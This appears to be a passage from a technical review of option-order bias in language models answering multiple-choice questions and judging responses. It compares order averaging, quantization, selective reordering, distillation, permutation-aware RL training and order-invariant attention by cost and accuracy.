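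How much a cache can save depends on the layout of the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues had judges compare short summaries of an article, putting the article first would have allowed the cached article to be reused for both orders. With the summaries first, only the instructions above them could be reused. Layout also affects the bias, so a user who switches layouts for speed should measure the bias again. When a judge compares long responses, the responses make up most of the prompt, and no layout allows much reuse.

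Another way to save computation is to reuse an option's stored results after it has moved, even though they are no longer exact. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge that chose among four candidate answers. The judge reused results stored when other copies of the model wrote the candidates. One method adjusted only the positions, and the other also applied a correction called KVCOMM, which recomputes a candidate when reuse looks unreliable. The table shows how often the judge picked the same candidate as it did with full computation in the same order, when each copy had seen the earlier candidates before writing its own.

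| Task | Positions adjusted, original order | Positions adjusted, shuffled | KVCOMM, original order | KVCOMM, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 31% | 27% | 67% | 40% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 51% | 20% | 88% | 52% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 65% | 24% | 57% | 22% |

After shuffling, adjusting the positions gave about 25% agreement, the rate expected from picking among four candidates at random, although KVCOMM kept more of the original choices on two of the three tasks. Accuracy was not a reliable sign of the damage. On the shuffled mathematics problems, the judge's final answers were right 64% of the time with KVCOMM and 71% with full computation, yet the judge picked the same candidate under both methods on only about half of the problems. Liang and colleagues think the judge becomes less able to compare candidates because the stored results for each one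 were computed without the candidates that now precede it. They did not test reuse between two orders of the same judging prompt, which might work better. A user should still recompute moved options unless a test on the judge being used shows that reuse is safe.

### Fewer bits or more orders

People who run a model on their own computer can make each pass cheaper by storing the weights less precisely. A standard weight takes 16 bits, and rounding it to fewer bits means less data to read from memory. Khan and colleagues asked whether it is better to spend a fixed amount of memory reading on precise weights or on extra orders. They price K orders with b-bit weights at

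K · (b + 0.25) / 16

in units of one 16-bit pass. The 0.25 covers a scaling factor stored for each group of 64 weights. The table compares several combinations with one 16-bit pass, using the same two Qwen3 models and 1,200 questions as in their averaging experiment.

| Weights | Orders | Cost | Accuracy change, 0.6B (points) | Accuracy change, 1.7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2 | 1.03 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
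| 6-bit | 2 | 0.78 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| 4-bit | 2 | 0.53 | −9.0 | −2.6 |
| 4-bit | 3 | 0.80 | −4.9 | −1.8 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.06 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| 3-bit | 4 | 0.81 | −23.4 | −39.4 |

Two orders at 6 bits took less compute and were more accurate than one 16-bit pass. Four orders at 4 bits tied with the 16-bit pass, since both differences were within sampling error. The 3-bit models again performed close to chance.

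Only part of the 6-bit gain comes from the second order, which added 2.4 and 2.3 points over a single 6-bit pass. A single 6-bit pass also scored 1.8 and 0.9 points higher than a single 16-bit pass. Khan and colleagues could not explain this difference and do not treat it as a real improvement.

For 4-bit models, adding precision is more efficient than averaging more orders. Averaging four orders raised their accuracy to roughly that of a single pass at 5.5 bits, but it multiplies the cost by four, while the extra precision would multiply it by less than 1.4. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend 6-bit weights, with one order for every 0.39 of a 16-bit pass in the budget, up to four orders. For budgets below 0.39 of a 16-bit pass, they recommend a single 4-bit pass.

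These results come from two very small models and the simplest kind of rounding, and better rounding methods lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits. In their simulation, Khan and colleagues rounded the weights but still calculated with 16-bit numbers, so the savings are theoretical. They report no running times because other jobs on the shared GPU changed the times by up to a factor of ten.

The figure of 0.78 is also too low if each pass reads the full table of token representations, which stayed at 16 bits and holds 26% of the smaller model's weights and 18% of the larger one's. In that case, two 6-bit orders read 1.10 times as much weight data as one 16-bit pass for the smaller model, and 1.00 times as much for the larger. They are still more accurate than the 16-bit pass, but they no longer read less data. If the orders run as one batch and share a single reading of the weights, extra orders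 don't increase the amount of weight data read.

### What one more correct judgment costs

Dividing the accuracy gain by the number of extra passes overstates the benefit of prior correction. In the experiments of Ok and colleagues, PriDe gained about 0.5 points. At 0.15 extra passes per four-option question, that is roughly 3 points per extra pass, slightly more than the reversal product, which gained 2.8 points with one extra pass. But running PriDe with a full extra pass per question would not gain 3 points, because a larger sample barely changes the prior. The ratio also grows without limit as the user applies the same prior to more questions, while the gain stays at about half a point.

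The gain from each additional pass is a more useful measure. Yuan and Yuan's results let us compare these gains for judges choosing among four responses. In the table, the second pass adds the reversed order, and the third and fourth complete a set of Williams orders. All figures are in percentage points.

| Judge | PriDe over one pass | Second pass over one pass | Third and fourth passes, each |
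|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The second pass usually adds the most, as it did for Khan and colleagues' small models. The exceptions are Qwen3.8-27B, where the later passes added just as much, and Olmo-Hybrid-7B, where they added more.

To decide whether more passes are worthwhile, let c be the price of a pass, m the number of extra passes per question, g the accuracy they add (as a fraction), and V the value of one more correct judgment. The extra passes pay for themselves if

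g · V > m · c, or equivalently V > m · c / g.

Suppose a pass costs 0.17 cents, the average for the largest Qwen3 judge in the Amazon example, and each additional correct judgment is worth 25 cents. With Gemma-4-31B's gains, the second pass produces one more correct judgment for every 45 comparisons, at a cost of about 8 cents. The third and fourth passes produce one for every 250 extra passes, at about 43 cents, so it makes sense to stop after averaging two orders. With Qwen3.8-27B's gains, each additional correct judgment costs about 13 cents, so all four orders are worth running.

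Extra passes can be worth their total cost even when the last few are not. For Gemma-4-31B, going from one order to four adds 3.0 points, worth 0.75 cents per comparison, and costs 0.51 cents. The last two passes, however, add only 0.20 cents of that value and cost 0.34 cents.

PriDe should be part of the comparison because it costs little. Yuan and Yuan estimated the judges' prior from 64 comparisons in four orders, which is 256 passes, or about 44 cents at the same price. Over 10,000 comparisons, Gemma-4-31B's gain of 0.4 points would give 40 more correct judgments at about 1 cent each. Averaging two orders is still 1.8 points more accurate than PriDe, and the additional correct judgments cost between 9 and 10 cents each. The second order is therefore still worth buying if a correct judgment is worth 25 cents, but PriDe would be the better choice at 5 cents.

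These thresholds are only as reliable as the measured gains. Each judge was tested on 500 comparisons, so a difference of a point or so could be chance, and halving g doubles the break-even value. Prompt length matters just as much. For the 150-token exam question, a pass costs 0.0034 cents, so even at a gain of one point per extra pass, an additional correct answer costs about a third of a cent. For short questions, waiting time and hardware capacity are likely to limit the number of passes before money does.

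The calculation so far gives no value to stability. If avoiding a changed answer is worth W, and the extra passes lower the pairwise flip rate by f, the condition becomes

g · V + f · W > m · c.

In Khan and colleagues' study, averaging over four orders at 4-bit precision took about as much compute as one 16-bit pass. It was no more accurate, but it lowered the pairwise flip rate by 10.6 points on the smaller model and 9.1 on the larger.

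## Getting the benefit of averaging with fewer passes

Many of the passes in an average don't change the final answer. If one option has the highest probability in all four orders of a question, it also has the highest average, so the first pass already gave the final answer. Averaging improves accuracy only on questions where the top option changes with the order. A user can therefore save passes by reordering the options only for questions where such a change seems likely. Someone who can change the model can also train it to give a stable answer in one pass, or alter how it reads the prompt so that the order of the options has no effect.

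### Reordering only the close questions

Questions flip mainly when the two leading options are close. Selective reordering uses this in three steps:

1. Run every question once and record the gap, which is the highest letter probability minus the second highest.
2. Run the questions with the smallest gaps, for example the lowest 30%, in three more orders.
3. Average the four passes for those questions and keep the first answer for the rest.

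Running 30% of the questions in four orders and the rest in one takes 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 passes per question on average, compared with 4 for a full rotation. PriDe, the baseline with the fewest passes, needs fewer than 1.9.

Ok and colleagues measured how well the gap separates flipping questions from stable ones. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a random flipping question has a smaller gap than a random stable one, so guessing would give 0.5. The median AUC was 0.85 across their combinations of model and benchmark, 0.91 in the most accurate third, and 0.78 in the least accurate third.

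The AUC does not directly give the share of flipping questions that a cutoff would catch. If 30% of the questions flip, and the gaps of flipping and stable questions can be rescaled to follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 gives these rough figures for four orders.

| Questions reordered | Passes per question | Flipping questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 28% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 66% |
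| 50% | 2.5 | 86% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 100% |

Selective reordering would keep about two-thirds of the accuracy gain at 1.9 passes, if the missed questions matter as much as the caught ones. That is not clearly better than running every question in two orders. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, adding a second order gave 66% of the four-order gain for the smaller model and 84% for the larger.

Selecting which questions to reorder is more useful when few questions flip. If 5% flip and the AUC is 0.91, reordering the closest 10% would catch about two-thirds of the flips, using an average of 1.3 passes per question.

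### Confident answers that still flip

The gap is less reliable on questions the model gets wrong, which are the only ones where averaging can help. Ok and colleagues found that it separates flipping questions from stable-correct ones with an AUC of 0.88, but from stable-wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.70. Some of the extra passes would therefore go to questions where the model is unsure but gives the same wrong answer every time.

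They also checked whether the result was circular, since the first answer supplies the gap and also helps decide whether a question counts as flipping. When they counted a question as flipping only if its other answers disagreed with one another, the AUC on benchmarks with at least three options fell from 0.87 to 0.82. It was 0.84 where the first answer was right and 0.63 where it was wrong. The 0.63 should be read with caution, because this count treats a question with one wrong answer followed by three identical right ones as stable, though averaging might well correct it.

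A strong letter preference can also make a close question look clear-cut. In the two-option example, X leads Y on content by 0.4. With a first-slot bonus of 1.0, the gap is 0.60 when X comes first and 0.29 when Y does, so a cutoff of 0.4 would reorder the question only when Y comes first. With a bonus of 4.0, the gaps are 0.98 and 0.95. The model looks almost certain both times, but it picks whichever option comes first. Dividing by an estimated letter prior before measuring the gap would bring it to 0.20 in both orders, if the estimate suited this question.

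Khan and colleagues give an example of confidence that does not carry over from a 16-bit model to its 4-bit version. They grouped questions by the 16-bit model's gap, averaged over orders, and checked how often two orders gave different answers in each version.

| Model | Weights | Flips, smallest gaps | Flips, largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16-bit | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4-bit | 79% | 51% |
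| Qwen3-1.7B | 16-bit | 70% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit | 59% | 17% |

The smaller 4-bit model flipped on half of the order pairs even for questions where the 16-bit version had been most confident. Khan and colleagues suspect that its strong preference for A is the cause, but they did not test this. For the smaller model, the rank correlation between a question's tendency to flip at 16 bits and at 4 bits was only 0.20, and for the larger model it was 0.64. Between 16 and 8 bits, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.97. A list of fragile questions made with one version of a model may therefore be nearly useless for a heavily rounded version.

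These gaps came from the 16-bit model, so the table does not test selection by the 4-bit model's own gap. Other results suggest that the 4-bit model's gap would also work poorly. In the smaller 4-bit model, a right answer had higher single-pass confidence than a wrong one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The share of four orders that agreed with the averaged answer was a better guide, scoring 65% on the same measure.

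A safer rule for such a model is to run every question in two orders and add two more only when the answers differ. If they differ on 28% of questions, as they did for the larger 16-bit model, this takes an average of 2 + 0.28 × 2 = 2.56 passes per question. The rule also works with a service that returns only text. It suits models that reason before answering too, because after a page of reasoning the final letter usually gets a probability close to one, so the gap carries little information. Both rules add some waiting time, since the extra orders cannot start until the first results are in.

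### Where strong models leave room for a test

Any selection rule needs a test set with enough flips to set the cutoff, and strong models produce few flips on easy benchmarks. Tamba tested gpt-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, and could detect position bias only at accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. Tamba attributes the lack of a clear signal below that range to the difficulty of the questions. Where the bias was detectable, weaker models showed a steady decline from A to D, while models in a narrow range of ability showed a drop mainly at D.

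Every frontier model scores too high on standard MMLU for averaging to help much. At 98% accuracy, averaging can add at most 2 points, so one pass is nearly always enough. If the same model scored 75% on a company's own questions, far more of its answers could change with the order, and MMLU results would not justify the choice of cutoff. It is better to choose the cutoff using questions as hard as the real ones.

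Tamba's test also checks whether answers favor particular positions. It would not detect flips that favor no position, although averaging could still correct some of them.

The same caution applies to claims that capable models have no position bias. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared ten setups in which models checked answers to questions about videos, and reports that weak models favour early options but that this bias is absent above a certain level of ability. The pattern depends heavily on one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision. Without it, accuracy and bias had no detectable relationship.

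### Training a model to give the averaged answer

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2024, Liusie and colleagues used the average over many orders as the teacher's output. The student is given each question in a single order and learns to match the averaged probabilities, so it needs only one pass once trained. For harder tasks, they also gave the student the teacher's single-pass answer and trained it to correct that answer. The students were much smaller than their teachers, and some were more accurate than a single pass of the teacher.

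Training a student model to copy the teacher's averages moves the extra passes from use to training. Running the teacher on 10,000 training questions in four orders takes 40,000 passes. The student saves three passes on each later question, so it makes up for those 40,000 after about 13,300 questions, not counting the compute used to train it. The student also learns the teacher's stable-wrong answers, because the averages include them.

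More recent methods use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers with a reward and makes answers like the higher-reward ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean. It treats two orders of a question as unrelated prompts, so it does not penalize a model for answering well in one order and badly in another.

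*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes PA-GRPO, a method that groups answers to the same question across different option orders. For a four-option question, it samples eight answers to each of five orders (four rotations and one reversed order) and compares each answer's reward with the mean over all 40. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. An answer earns another +1 if it matches the most common choice in the group, and −1 if it does not. Leaving out small terms for length and format, the total rewards are as follows.

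| | Matches the most common choice | Differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2 |

The reward strongly favors the most common choice when that choice is right. When it is wrong, repeating it receives the same reward as giving the correct answer, so the consistency reward cancels the incentive to correct the mistake. Doubling the weight on consistency would reward the repeated mistake more than the correct answer. In the experiments, doubling the weight slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on all seven benchmarks.

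The most relevant comparison is one pass of the trained model against many passes of the untrained one. The table shows percent accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning. TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Untrained, one pass | Untrained, vote over 24 orders | Trained, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 73.0 | 78.9 | 86.5 |
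| TinyMMLU | 54.2 | 57.0 | 66.5 |
| GPQA | 27.3 | 27.2 | 31.0 |

One pass after training beat 24 passes before training, but most of the gain has little to do with comparing orders. The model was trained on MMLU's training questions, and ordinary GRPO with the same training budget did nearly as well. Across three models and three sets of exam questions, PA-GRPO was only 0.3 to 2.6 points more accurate than GRPO. That range excludes one GRPO score, 56.6% for Qwen3-8B on TinyMMLU, which is too low to be consistent with the other figures reported for the same run.

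The consistency results are clearer. PA-GRPO gave more consistent answers than GRPO in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, the share of response pairs that got the same verdict in both orders rose by 2 to 12 points on four judging benchmarks. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-32B, at less than 2 points on each.

As with averaging, some of the newly stable verdicts are wrong. On MT-Bench, the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 3% to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 13% to 17% for Qwen3-32B. The stability also depends partly on the prompt format. On PreferenceBench, another judging benchmark, the trained Llama model gave the same verdict on 87% of pairs when letters and positions changed together, as they had in training. This fell to 63% when only the letters changed and 67% when only the positions changed.

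PA-GRPO takes a lot of computation to save passes. With 40 answers per question and two rounds of training, the model must write 80,000 answers for every 1,000 four-option training questions. Averaging over four orders adds three passes per question, so it would use 80,000 extra passes on about 27,000 questions.

### Rewarding accuracy in every order

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, trained models to ignore the order of worked examples and retrieved documents instead of answer options. They call their method dual group advantage optimization, or DGAO. The model answers each question once in each of eight orders, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Let R be the reward for one answer, G the mean over the question's eight orders, and b the mean over all the questions in the batch. Training then follows the value

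α · (G − b) + (1 − α) · (R − G).

The first term favors questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favors the correct answers within a question. In the experiments, α is 0.5, so G cancels and leaves half of R − b, the ordinary reward minus the batch average. The main version of DGAO therefore has no separate incentive for stability. It rewards correct answers in every order, which a model can give only if its answers are stable.

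This incentive worked better than training the model on the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on eight orders of each question gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning on one order in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 15.6 points. DGAO raised accuracy in all 15, by up to 3.8 points, and raised consistency in 14. On SearchQA, where the model answers from retrieved documents, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.5%, and the share of orders giving its most common answer rose from 81.2% to 84.7%. These tests used models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the gains may not extend to answer options.

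Shuffling the options during training is simpler, and its effect resembles that of prior correction. *Maya a1* (2026) compares versions of a decision model trained with and without shuffling on a 12-option question, using 270 texts and 24 random orders for each. Shuffling removed most of the slot preference, reducing the variation in accuracy with the correct option's slot from 4.5 points to 1.4, which is within the range of chance. But the flip rate fell only from 13.0% to 10.7%, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

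### Models that cannot see the order

Two parts of a standard language model make the order of the options matter. Causal attention lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Positional encoding gives every token a number for its place in the prompt. MIT News describes a theoretical analysis suggesting that causal attention alone favors the beginning of a text, even if the training data does not.

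A model can treat the options as an unordered set if its designers change both parts:

1. Every option starts from the same position number.
2. Tokens in one option can draw on the question and on their own option, but not on the other options.
3. Tokens after the options can draw on all of them.

Moving an option then leaves its internal representation unchanged, and the final tokens receive the same set of representations in every order. Set-LLM (2025) takes a similar approach, replacing standard attention and positions with versions designed for sets, but the changed model needs further training. PINE (2024) works without further training. It lets the options attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions by relevance, as computed by the model, instead of by their order in the list.

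The changes can reduce accuracy, because the original model learned from ordered text. Yuan and Yuan tested a variant of PINE on the same tasks they used for Williams orders. The table shows percent accuracy. Williams averaging took six passes on MMLU-Pro and four on RewardBench 2.

| Task | Model | One ordinary pass | PINE variant | Williams orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-4-31B | 69.8 | 63.4 | 76.5 |
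| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Olmo-3-7B | 39.2 | 35.8 | 44.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-4-31B | 82.2 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 45.8 | 62.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Olmo-3-7B | 42.8 | 46.8 | 52.6 |

The variant lost 3 to 7 points on the exam questions but gained 2 and 4 points for two of the three judges. It was less accurate than Williams averaging throughout. It was also slower, with a median response taking 1.9 to 3.8 times as long as a batch of six Williams orders, partly because it handled prompts one at a time.

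Yuan and Yuan warn that their variant is "not a validated reference" version of PINE, so these losses may not reflect the original method. On MMLU-Pro, between 32% and 60% of the variant's answers still changed when the options moved. One reason is that the letters stayed in the prompt. If "heat" moves from A to D, the text "A. heat" becomes "D. heat", so even a model that ignores order receives a different set of options. Changing attention and positions cannot remove a model's preference for a particular letter.

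A second test of PINE has a similar problem. With Llama-3.2-3B, Chu and colleagues found that accuracy on five datasets was 5.3 to 7.4 points lower than the fine-tuned baseline's, and consistency was 5.9 to 8.2 points lower. A method that ignored the order would have been almost perfectly consistent, so this implementation probably did not work as intended.

Removing the letters makes the approach more promising. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) first tested this change alone, giving LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, 191 questions in every order of the options. The model gave the same answer in every order on 17% of the questions when it chose a letter, and on 61% when they removed the letters and scored the text of each option instead. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 47%. The remaining sensitivity to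 order came mainly from causal attention and positional encoding, and a small part came from numerical rounding.

They then gave the options shared positions and blocked attention between them. This made three small models much more stable but lowered their average accuracy. To recover the accuracy, they trained the modified model to match the original model's option probabilities on questions in their original order. The modified model needed no examples in other orders, because its structure already made it stable.

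Averaged over the tasks, the student model with a single pass was about as accurate as a majority vote over several orders, or better. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning of the same modified models by 2.0 to 4.2 points. The teacher supplied only single-pass answers, so training on averaged answers might improve the student further.

Such changes require access to the model's internals and a suitable architecture. Yuan and Yuan could not apply their PINE variant to four of their seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B, because those models process part of the text with components that read tokens strictly in sequence. Order averaging works on all of them without modification.
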